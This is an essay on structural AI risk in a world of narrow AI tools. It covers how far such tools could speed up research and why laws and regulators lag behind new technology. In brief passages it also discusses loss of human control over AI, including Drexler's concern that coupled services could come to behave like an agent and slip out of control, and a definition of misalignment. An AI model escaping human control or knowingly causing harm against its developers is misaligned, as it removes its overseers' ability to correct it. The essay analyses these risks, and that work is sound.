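# Rapid technological change without general AI as a source of structural risk

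## Structural risk and a world of narrow AI tools

Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment a technology creates, and changing one actor's behaviour would barely reduce it. Climate change is the usual example from outside computing. Engines and power stations work as designed, hardly anyone who burns fuel wants to warm the planet, and one driver giving up a car makes no measurable difference. AI policy researchers adopted the idea in the late 2010s because many of the harms they feared from AI were of this kind.

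Much of the writing on AI risk concerns general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, and the chance that people lose control of it. If AI instead greatly sped up science and technology while every system remained a tool that people direct, laws, markets, social norms and the balance of military power would still have to adjust to a stream of new technologies. They might adjust more slowly than the technologies arrived. Whether that mismatch alone could cause large harms depends mostly on structural risk, a term that people use in different ways.

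### The one-agent test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) set out the concept of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Analysts at the time mostly divided the dangers of AI into accident risk and misuse risk. Accident risk comes from a system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse risk comes from people using a system for harmful ends, such as forging a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found both notions useful but argued that they direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. That focus favors remedies that act on the same link, such as ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous products, and punishment for culprits. The chain is often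 much longer, and a government could intervene earlier.

The structural view starts from situations in which changing one agent would not substantially reduce the chance of harm. By contrast, someone analysing misuse asks what would have happened if the malicious user had had other motives or no access, and someone analysing an accident asks what would have happened if the engineer had been more patient or competent. In both cases, the change should make harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. Their historical example is the railway timetables that may have hurried Europe into war in 1914, although the trains ran as intended.

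Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty firms each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If one firm stops altogether, the chance falls only to about 62 percent, while a rule that halves the risk at all twenty lowers it to about 40 percent. Competition can further reduce the benefit of one firm stopping, since rivals may take over its business.

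### Technology changes structure, and structure changes technology

Even when a new technology works properly and nobody intends harm, it can change the situation in which people make decisions and push competent, well-meaning people towards harmful or risky choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give several economic examples. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, it favours big companies and can produce monopolies. If it makes machines a cheaper substitute for labour, it displaces workers. If it makes data easier to collect and sell, it reduces privacy.

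Clarke and Whittlestone's essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, adds a case in which AI makes it possible and attractive to move faster in risky fields such as biotechnology. The results then reach people who use them to do a great deal of damage. Misuse is the direct cause of the harm, but AI had raised the probability of that misuse much earlier by changing what was worth developing and how soon.

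The standard example of structure influencing technology is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the case a plain accident. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit, and better vision software would not have relieved that pressure.

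The example fits the one-agent test imperfectly. A single manager who insisted on keeping the brake enabled would probably have saved this victim, but could not have changed the pressure on every other team testing such cars. The case is therefore structural only if the question concerns the rate of such crashes across an industry. That reading is enough for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, since their remedy is regulation and liability law that binds all competitors at once. They add that this remedy is harder to achieve between states, because states have no legitimate authority above them.

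The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a familiar market failure in which harms are diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or fall on third parties, so a firm bears only part of them and has less reason to spend on safety. A firm that holds back a release for more testing may also lose market share to less careful rivals. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues from three past technological disasters that AI developers can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. These cases were chosen because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations with the same habits avoid one. They are better evidence that such drift is possible than that it is likely.

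### Disputes over the concept

Clarke and Whittlestone had noticed people using "structural risk" in different senses. Their main clarification is that the term refers primarily to a perspective, and only secondarily to a category. One can examine any risk, including accidents and misuse, for the incentives behind it. They argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. They allow that people may still define a category of risks in which structural causes matter most, as long as those people say that they are doing so and accept vague boundaries. In the comments below the essay, one author later went further, writing that harm comes from malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and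 that sorting cases by whichever cause "mostly" explains them now seemed an unnecessary abstraction.

This is a fair criticism of sorting, but it applies less to the one-agent test, because the test can be treated as a matter of degree. In the illustration with twenty firms, stopping one firm removes about 3 percent of the risk, while stopping a lone bomb-maker removes nearly all of it. Real cases fall somewhere between these two, and knowing roughly where helps a government decide whether to look for a culprit or change a rule.

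In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects that "accident" suggests an unforeseeable event and so excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who intended exactly what happened. He instead expects reckless deployment by people who are somewhat selfish and will accept a little risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, is structural in this way. He mainly objects to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the related criticism that the split neglects structural risks, some of which also shape accidents and misuse.

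Several readers disagreed with Krueger in the comments. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the words had the opposite connotations, since people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted to keep some word for a catastrophe that the people who switched on the system did not want, because newcomers tend to assume that the danger must be deliberate. He was also unsure how much of the argument was about the word "accident" and how much was about the world. The exchange did not settle which word to use, but Krueger seems right on the substance. The Uber engineers did not want to hurt anyone, but they must have known that a car without its emergency brake was less safe. Neither "accident" nor "misuse" is a good description of a known risk taken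 under commercial pressure.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper led by Shah and co-written by Dafoe, drops the accident category. It distinguishes misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes (the system causes harm without knowing that it will) and structural risks, and stresses that the four areas overlap. It defines structural risks in two ways. The summary extends the one-agent test to AI systems, describing harms from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The body describes harms that no human or AI intends, and whose cause lasts long enough that in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it.

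The clause about time separates structural risks from mistakes, which happen within a short run of outputs while the social setting stays roughly constant, but it causes trouble when technology changes rapidly. If new technologies come into use quickly enough, there is less time to counteract each harm, while the time between a technology's wide use and an effective legal, market or social response may not shrink. A harm could then pass the one-agent test but leave too little time for a response, which would make it structural under the paper's summary but not under its later definition. The one-agent test is the better guide for fast change because it applies at any pace.

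In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) sorts structural risks by cause: antecedent structural causes, which lie in society; antecedent AI system causes, which lie in the technology; and deleterious feedback loops between the two. The first two correspond roughly to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions, so Kilian's main addition is the feedback loops. One would arise if competition led a firm to release a product early and the release then intensified the competition. Such a problem gets worse while legislators discuss it. Kilian proposes to study these dynamics through scenario mapping, simulation and exploratory foresight. These methods can show how a loop might run, but they are of little use for estimating how strong any actual loop is.

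Structural risks (*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls much the same group "systemic risks") tend to fall outside the work of people who make AI systems safe. Shah and colleagues leave them out of scope because each tends to need its own approach, and often new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, also excludes them from its target risks, though neither exclusion is based on a judgement that the risks are small. Its examples of structural risks include the slow loss of skills among people who rely on AI for analysis, and a society that suffers more from power cuts because its whole economy runs on AI.

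### Three conditions

A world of rapid technological change without general AI meets three conditions. Its AI systems are narrow tools, each of which does a bounded kind of task. People choose each tool's goals, decide whether and how to use it, and can stop it. And the tools help technology change much faster than it did before.

A narrow tool can still be powerful. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and Shah and colleagues credit it with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. It doesn't run a laboratory or plan research, and a biologist decides which protein to examine and what to do with the answer. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues for building tools of this kind instead of general AI. But human control of each tool doesn't guarantee that anyone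 controls their combined effect, because the tools are directed by rival companies, ministries and armies with conflicting aims.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest model of such a world. Drexler disputes the assumption that very advanced AI must be a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals, and proposes "comprehensive AI services" instead. He starts from AI research, which consists of many separate tasks, such as searching for better network designs, testing systems and monitoring them in use. Engineers can automate these tasks piece by piece. This automation speeds up research, which yields tools that automate more of it, without any system having to rewrite itself.

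The products of this research are services, and Drexler's model case is language translation. A translation system takes in a text, returns a translation, and is done. It may draw on deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency focus all of that knowledge on translating. They can also test a stable product thoroughly before release. Services can combine into larger ones, as a self-driving car combines perception with planning. Drexler thinks work on basic algorithms can be fast and open-ended while people carefully manage the applications that act in the world, which are outside that inner research loop.

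Drexler does not present the result as safe. Services could help people build dangerous agents or strengthen people who mean harm. They could also cause disruption without any malice, because he expects one person's useful service to threaten someone else's business, job, privacy or military security. Both sides may then have legitimate interests, so the conflict is political, legal and economic, and engineers cannot settle it. Other services might please the people they harm. A group of coupled services might also begin to behave like an agent although nobody designed it to, and people would then lose control of the services without anyone deciding to give it up.

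Drexler's model goes beyond a world of narrow tools because its services include the development of new services. The collection can therefore come to perform almost any task, and so amount to general AI, even if each service is narrow. The report's subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, reflects this. A world without general AI resembles an earlier stage of the model, in which services cover many tasks in research and engineering and people do the rest. Drexler's argument also gives a reason to doubt that this stage would last, since automated development tends to keep extending what the services can do unless someone deliberately limits it.

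The present does not meet these conditions, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are already general and partly autonomous. In 2025, Shah and colleagues traced the shift from specialised programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue to single models that translate, write code, do mathematics and interpret images. Developers now adapt one general model to many services, often using only written instructions, whereas Drexler pictured many specialised systems. Buyers also have reasons to want generality and autonomy, since an agent that earns money with little supervision appeals to its owner regardless of the risk it poses to others.

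The world of narrow tools is thus a hypothetical in which AI speeds up technology but stays narrow and under human direction. These harms could still occur there. The hypothetical is useful because it removes one much-discussed cause of disaster, machines that pursue their own goals, but keeps the pace of change. A society that had built general AI and kept it under control would also face any harms that remain.

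## How much narrow tools could speed up science and technology

The harm from rapid change depends partly on its speed, and the best-known argument for a very large acceleration concerns AI that is not narrow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. Much of their reasoning applies to research in general, so it helps identify where narrow tools would fall short of that acceleration.

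### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a century of progress by the pace of the recent past. They assume that the number of researchers normally grows by about 4 percent a year, and that this raises total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.25 percent a year. At that rate, productivity would reach about 3.5 times its starting level in a hundred years, so "a century in a decade" means the same rise in ten years.

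To find out how much research this would take, they use an idea production function, a standard equation in growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns. The first, λ, reflects what economists call "stepping on toes", which means that when more people work at the same time, some of them duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a hundred times as much effort in one year speeds up research only about thirtyfold. The second, β, reflects "fishing out", which means that researchers find the easy ideas early and the remaining ones take more work. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose roughly twentyfold, while technology kept improving at about the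 same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4 based on such data. With this β, once technology has improved 3.5-fold, the same effort yields only about a twentieth of the percentage gain it did at the start.

For technology to grow ten times as fast from the first day, research effort must immediately rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Fishing out would then slow progress unless effort also kept growing at ten times its usual rate, 40 percent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade. Together, the two increases multiply effort by roughly 620. Research effort could not realistically jump overnight, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find that without the jump it has to double about once a year, or grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

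The number of AI researchers might grow faster than the number of human researchers ever could, because developers keep making models cheaper to run and keep buying more chips to run them on. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that these two trends together multiplied the number of AI systems that could work at a given level of ability by about 25 a year. In their conservative scenario, AI matches the world's human researchers just as the largest training runs stop growing, and its research effort then rises only fivefold a year. Even that growth would multiply AI research effort by ten million in a decade. According to their equation, this would raise productivity about fiftyfold, the equivalent of more than three hundred years of ordinary progress.

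MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that research also takes laboratory equipment, physical work and experiments that can't be sped up, such as drug trials in people. To allow for this, they assume that a century of progress in a decade needs ten times more effort than the equation implies, or about a 10,000-fold increase in all. Their conservative scenario still exceeds that a thousand times over. But the tenfold allowance is a round number that they don't derive from anything, and a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how much depends on it. The footnote, which credits the economist Philip Trammell with the point, supposes that extra researchers take on the tasks that can be done in parallel until almost nothing is left except waiting for experiments that must be done in sequence. Progress then rises with the logarithm of effort, so ten million times more effort lifts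 annual productivity growth from 1.5 to 19.6 percent. This is a thirteenfold acceleration, but the calculation omits fishing out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a tenfold acceleration is no longer clear once it is included.

So even for AI that can do nearly everything a researcher does, the conclusion depends more on how much extra thinking speeds up research than on how fast AI grows. The main result would hold even if the estimate of AI growth were off by a factor of a thousand, but it might not hold under a different assumption about experiments.

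### Why narrow tools would not be enough

The equation has a single S, which means that an hour of AI work can replace an hour of any researcher's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse justify this by starting their analysis when AI reaches parity with human researchers, meaning that AI systems "can collectively perform almost all the research-relevant cognitive work that humans can". A narrow tool adds effort at only one kind of task.

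Biologists have used AlphaFold to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to match its output from one year. But AlphaFold mainly supplies final structures. Biologists still have to find out what a protein does, whether blocking it helps patients and whether the drug that blocks it is safe. Adding all the saved hours to S would therefore wrongly imply that progress in biology had already accelerated explosively.

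The word "collectively" in their definition leaves open another route, in which many narrow tools could together cover all of research. Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker who works on AI risk, described something similar in 2021. He used the name PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", for AI that could automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. He allowed that it might be a collection of systems and might be narrower than general AI.

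Like Drexler's services, a collection of systems that together made up PASTA could leave people little to direct, even if each system were a bounded tool. PASTA would not need to be able to run a court or raise a child, so it could fall short of general AI and still fall outside a scenario limited to narrow tools. If people still meaningfully direct research, they still do some of the work, and how much research speeds up depends on how long their part takes.

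### The bottleneck formula

A bottleneck is a slow step that limits a whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose that tools take over a share s of the time a research project used to need, and do that part k times as fast. The rest takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If tools do 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its old time, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the tools did their 80 percent instantly, the project would run only five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires the automated share, s, to be at least 0.9, and at exactly 0.9 the automated part would have to take no time.

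| Share of research time automated (illustration) | Automated part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Making an already fast tool faster soon does little to shorten the whole project. In the example where the tool speeds up 80 percent of the work, the share of project time spent on the remaining human and physical work rises from a fifth to more than two thirds. Further speedups then require automating that work too, which also creates commercial pressure to develop general AI.

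The formula covers only the time one project takes, so it can understate how much tools help a whole field. A laboratory that can plan experiments with less effort may run more of them at once. Better predictions can also help it avoid experiments that would have failed, so that twice as many projects might succeed even if none finishes sooner. People can also redesign a process around a new tool and remove a slow step altogether. But the formula can also overstate the benefit, because checking what the tools produce is new work.

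MacAskill and Moorhouse give several answers to the problem of bottlenecks, but these don't all apply equally to narrow tools. One is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could race ahead even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is also true with narrow tools, and a single fast-moving field could produce something dangerous. They also expect researchers to replace some experiments with simulations, which are a familiar kind of narrow tool. Their remaining answers depend on AI with general research ability. Such AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into designing the most informative experiments, or master many sciences and carry insights between them. A set of tools that each do a bounded job could do much less of either.

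### Automating research without automating production

Faster research does not necessarily make the economy grow faster for long. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, finds that growth rises dramatically under almost any standard assumptions if machines can replace workers in producing goods, including more machines. If machines replace only researchers, the effect on growth is ambiguous.

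Trammell and Korinek use nearly the same equation as MacAskill and Moorhouse. When computers do the research, better technology makes the economy richer, a richer economy buys more computers, and these do more research. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on λ/β, which measures how much extra research effort helps relative to how fast ideas get harder to find. A ratio above 1 gives explosive growth. One well-known estimate for the whole economy is about 1/3, so the loop fades. Automated research would then raise long-run technological growth only from a third to a half of the rate of population growth, though progress would first surge as computing power poured into research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human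 researchers.

The ratio varies widely between industries. It may be about 5 in semiconductors, because chips kept improving quickly while the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast. It also appears to exceed 1 for software efficiency. These figures ignore whatever chips and software gained from advances elsewhere, so they may be too high. But computing is the field where automated research is most likely to speed up further automated research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study this in a more general growth model. Trammell and Korinek note that in this model, better hardware and better software can both increase the number of effective researchers.

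Other growth models are less favourable. If some experiments must follow one another, research has a maximum speed, and automation only brings the economy to it sooner. The need for profit can also limit growth. A firm invests in a new process because it expects to stay ahead of rivals for a while, so it has little reason to invest if they will overtake it within months. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion and colleagues in which this effect causes AI to reduce growth on balance. New technology in the model needs two stages of research, and AI speeds up only one. Firms that succeed at the other stage then have a shorter monopoly, so they invest less.

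That model is theoretical and unsupported by data, but it is closer to a world of narrow tools than most of the others because AI does part of the research and people do the rest. In the models with explosive growth, computers can replace researchers entirely. Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities for these outcomes, so their review is more useful for showing what an acceleration would require than for predicting one.

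### What AI tools have done to science so far

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million research papers in six natural sciences, from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods and checked its classifications against those of human experts. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. Most of the period predates chatbots, and many of the papers used older, narrow tools such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes.

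Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner. The advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, though they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused it. Ambitious scientists with well-funded laboratories may simply be more likely to adopt new methods.

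The effects on science as a whole are less encouraging. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then measured how widely equal-sized samples spread. AI papers spread 4.63 percent less widely than others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. They describe "lonely crowds" that gather around popular problems without building on each other's work, so that more of it overlaps. They also found that the use of AI in a topic was strongly related to the supply of data, but almost unrelated to the topic's earlier impact or funding.

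The 4.63 percent figure is the difference between two groups of papers. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so science as a whole cannot have shrunk by that much. The figure still matters for the equation above, because overlapping work is what economists call "stepping on toes". Trammell and Korinek suggest that large integrated AI systems might duplicate less work than separate human researchers do, which would raise λ. Narrow tools may lower λ if everyone uses the same ones on the same data. In that case, three times as many papers per scientist is a poor guide to how much faster a field learns.

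### From code to finished software

Software offers a cleaner test of the bottleneck idea, because programmers work in stages and leave a public record of each. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year would have been using it privately.

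The study compared autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, with agents that write code alongside the programmer and agents that finish a task on their own. Developers who had adopted all three made 180 percent more commits, the small bundles of changes that programmers record, and worked on 50 percent more projects. Their releases, the finished versions that other people can install, rose by only 30 percent. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised the number of lines written by 741 percent but releases by only 20 percent.

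Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work still needed to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, even unlimited AI output can raise final output only to a ceiling. The bottleneck formula assumes the extreme case, an elasticity of zero. For example, if AI made code-writing instant and releases rose by 30 percent, the formula would imply that code-writing had been about 23 percent of the work of making a release.

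Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that releases increased from mid-2025. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional software was poor or people need longer to discover it, and the data don't show which.

The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which is a large omission, and it measures quality only through ratings and downloads. It is also an imperfect guide to a world of narrow tools, because its coding agents run on general models and agents built on narrower models would probably do less. But programmers have had only a few years to reorganise their work around these tools, and the 30 percent could grow as they adapt.

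### Drug development

Medicine has the clearest physical bottleneck. The median time a company spent on clinical development, from the first trial in people to approval, was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that sells health-care data and runs trials. IQVIA blames slow recruitment of patients, long trials and the gaps between trials. Its *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) found that recruitment took about 16 months per trial and that the gaps added up to about 17 months over a whole programme.

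The series shows no steady acceleration. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade magazine, reports IQVIA's latest figures as 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025. IQVIA had earlier given 9.3 for 2024, so changes of a few months between editions mean little. A study in *JAMA Health Forum* used a different measure, the time from the first trial to a decision to pay for the drug. It covered 519 drugs that American regulators approved between 2014 and 2022. The median was 9.3 years in the United States and ranged from 8.9 to 11.1 years in France, Germany and Switzerland (Al-Faruque, 2026). In all four countries, clinical development took longer than decisions by regulators and payers (AJMC, 2026), so speeding up those decisions would not remove most of the delay.

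These numbers show how long the slow step, clinical development, takes. Suppose that finding a drug and testing it in the laboratory takes five years and clinical development takes ten. Tools that did all the early work instantly would shorten the process from fifteen years to ten, a 1.5-fold speed-up. The numbers are not evidence that AI has failed to speed up medicine, because a drug approved in 2025 after ten years of clinical development entered trials around 2015, before most of the relevant tools existed.

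AI may help more by choosing better drugs. IQVIA's *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (2026) reports higher success rates among small, young drug companies that built their research around AI, but no effect on the industry's overall speed. These companies differ from large ones in many other ways, so this is only an early sign. If it holds up, patients would get more new drugs, but no single drug would arrive much sooner.

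### The case that diffusion takes decades

An invention changes little until people use it. This is the central point of *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because each stage between a new method and its wide use has its own speed limit. They think this would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

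Safety is one limit on how much narrow tools can speed up science and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. More complex tools are hard to test. For example, a program by the health-records company Epic was supposed to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

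How quickly organisations adapt also limits how much narrow tools can speed up progress. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise productivity. Factory owners benefited only after they rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI is following a similar path. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. New knowledge about people also requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies will not and should not let such experiments expand without restriction.

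Some of this is already out of date. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) examined over 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers and estimated that AI writes 29 percent of the functions that American programmers produce in the programming language Python. That measures how much of the work AI does, which Narayanan and Kapoor said adoption surveys leave out. Still, AI is easy to adopt in programming, because programmers already work on computers, can test a result in seconds and don't need to rebuild a factory. Demirer and colleagues also found that use of new applications was flat, which is the kind of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

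MacAskill and Moorhouse's side would reply that the average pace of progress can rise steeply even if hospitals and courts don't change. A stronger objection, at least about risk, is that some technologies matter before they spread. A new weapon can matter once a single army adopts it, and a dangerous pathogen once a single laboratory has it. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes mostly from products that thousands of cautious organisations must adopt before anything changes. It is persuasive about productivity and the arrival of AI in medicine or law, but much less so about technologies that a few determined users can use for their own ends.

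Their safety limits also depend on someone enforcing them. Drug regulators slow medicine because legislatures gave them the power to, often after people had been hurt. A field that hardly exists yet may have no regulator to slow it, and laws tend to change more slowly than technology.

### A range of speeds

No study has measured how much narrow tools could accelerate a whole field, so any range is a matter of judgement. The range below combines the measured results with the bottleneck formula and assumes that people have had about a decade to reorganise their work around good tools.

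| Field | What would hold it back | Plausible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, algorithms and simulation | People choosing problems and judging results | 2 to 5 |
| Software | Review, release and finding users | 1.3 so far; perhaps 2 to 3 |
| Laboratory science with plentiful data | Experiments and equipment | 1.5 to 3 |
| Drug development | Clinical trials | 1 to 1.5, with more drugs succeeding |
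| Changes to factories, hospitals and public services | Reorganisation and safety rules | Close to 1 at first |

The top row is the least certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect theoretical fields to move fastest because they have few experiments to wait for. But the remaining work is thinking, and narrow tools by definition leave a good part of that to people. A tenfold acceleration would need tools that did at least nine tenths of the thinking, and it is hard to call such tools narrow. Narrow tools can accelerate single tasks this much, however. They sped up protein prediction far more than tenfold, and could do the same for other bounded problems with plenty of data and a clear test of success.

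Chips are hard to place in the table. Research on them has been unusually productive, and better chips make every other tool cheaper, but each generation needs new factories. If chips, software and automated research did start to speed each other up, progress in computing could exceed the ranges above, although people would then direct rather little of the research.

For technology as a whole, a lasting speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times seems a reasonable reading of this evidence. A century of progress at the old pace would then take between 33 and 67 years. That is far slower than a century of progress in a decade, but at the faster end, someone who started work at 25 would see more than a hundred years' worth of change before retiring.

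## Why laws and regulators fall behind

Faster technological change would cause little extra harm if the people who deal with its harms sped up as well. Usually, a technology spreads, someone notices harm, researchers gather enough evidence to connect the harm to its cause, a government makes a rule, and officials enforce it. Response time is the time from wide use to an effective response, even when customers or social norms solve the problem without a law.

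Each step is slow for its own reasons. Some diseases take decades to develop, however good the laboratories are, and researchers must compare people who were exposed with people who weren't. Legislatures have fixed calendars, companies can challenge a rule in court, and inspectors need training before they can enforce it.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named this delay "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture, such as tools, machines and buildings, from adaptive culture, meaning the laws, customs and institutions people use to adjust to material conditions. He argued that material culture usually changes first, so people live for a time under rules that suited the old conditions.

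Ogburn's most detailed case was industrial accidents in the United States. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Factories and railways made injuries common, but judges let employers escape liability if the worker had accepted the risk, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Workers' compensation laws, which pay injured people without a lawsuit, suited the new conditions better. Ogburn thought the country needed them by 1850–1870, but most industrial states had them only by about 1915, roughly half a century late. Applying the accident rate of 1913 to earlier years, he estimated that 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. He thought earlier laws would have prevented some of these deaths by giving employers a reason to make work safer.

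Ogburn gave several reasons for the delay in passing workers' compensation laws. Most state legislatures met only every two years. Workers needed the laws, but society as a whole had to agree to them, including the employers who would pay. Courts also struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Germany had passed a compensation law in the 1880s, so industrial machinery did not make a fifty-year lag inevitable.

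*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics attacked Ogburn's concept of cultural lag as subjective. A lag begins when reform should have begun, and a factory owner in 1860 might have denied that any reform was due. Ogburn himself found this date hard to determine. Measuring the lag from when a technology came into wide use removes some of the judgement, but people can still disagree about which harms deserve a response and which responses are effective.

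### Why acting early is hard

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why attempts to make rules before a technology spreads often fail. To avoid a harm, people must know that the technology causes it and be able to change the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how these two conditions conflict. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects become clear only after people use it widely and build it into their economic and social lives, when changing it is expensive.

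Before most households owned cars, for example, a city could have kept its shops and jobs near railway stations at modest cost, but few planners foresaw the traffic. Planners understood it well once suburbs had grown up around roads, but by then they could do little about it.

Faster adoption makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. Suppose a product's harm takes ten years to become visible. If the product takes twenty years to spread, regulators learn of the harm when the product is half adopted. If it spreads in five, they learn of the harm when everyone already depends on the product. Collingridge therefore favoured technologies that people can easily correct after finding a mistake. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, relate his work to more recent concerns about accountability and public involvement in innovation.

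Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, adds that the law itself may be getting slower. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he describes legislation as often gridlocked and regulation as frequently "ossified", while technology develops ever faster. He and his colleagues call this gap the pacing problem. It leaves some technologies under obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight.

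*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives an example from US ozone regulation. Congress tied its requirements for reducing ozone pollution to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to update that standard periodically. Once the EPA did so, the requirements no longer made sense. Congress could have avoided this mistake without predicting any invention, because the statute itself provided for the change.

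Marchant's evidence for acceleration includes growth in computing power, DNA sequencing and nanotechnology patents. These figures show that some regulators oversee technologies that keep changing. But they don't show how many harmful technologies come into use each year, which matters more for the total burden on lawmakers.

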